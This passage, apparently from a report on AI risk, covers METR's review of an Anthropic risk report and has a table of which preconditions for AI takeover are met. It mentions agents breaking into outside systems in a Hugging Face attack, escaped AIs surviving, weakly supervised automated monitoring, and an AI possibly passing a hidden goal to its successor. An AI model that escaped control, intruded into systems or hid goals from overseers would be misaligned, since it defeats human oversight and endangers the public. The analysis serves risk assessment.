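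In May, METR had concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model, which METR thought was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Within six months, METR reported a doubling of speed at a company where Claude did not work alone on anything.

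The reassurance about catastrophe therefore applies only to one company and to models it had in July. It is still the most direct outside judgement of these risks at a leading developer, because METR could see both a private version of the report and the public one.

### Which of the assumed conditions exist

The conditions for a takeover that starts inside an AI company are the closest to being met and are changing the fastest. A takeover from outside the company needs a secure base that no AI is known to have. A takeover through the economy and the military depends on years of further delegation to AI, unless armed forces have automated much more than they have revealed.

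| Family of scenarios | Met | Partly met | Absent or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs acting from outside | Agents can break into outside systems and organise themselves in large groups, as they did in the Hugging Face attack | Companies run tens of thousands of agents, but on machines that people can switch off | Absent: a secure base, and an industrial base that can manage without people. Unknown: whether escaped AIs could survive for long |
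| Takeover that starts inside an AI company | AI writes most of Anthropic's code and probably speeds up its research | Claude leads about a quarter of the work; automated systems do most of the monitoring | Absent: AIs that choose research priorities or outperform the best researchers. Unknown: whether an AI could give its successor a hidden goal |
| AIs already running much of the economy and the military | AI is in everyday use in software and many kinds of business | AI does large parts of some jobs, usually with people checking the results | Absent: networks of companies that AI runs alone, and vast robot armies. Unknown: how far armed forces rely on AI for critical functions |
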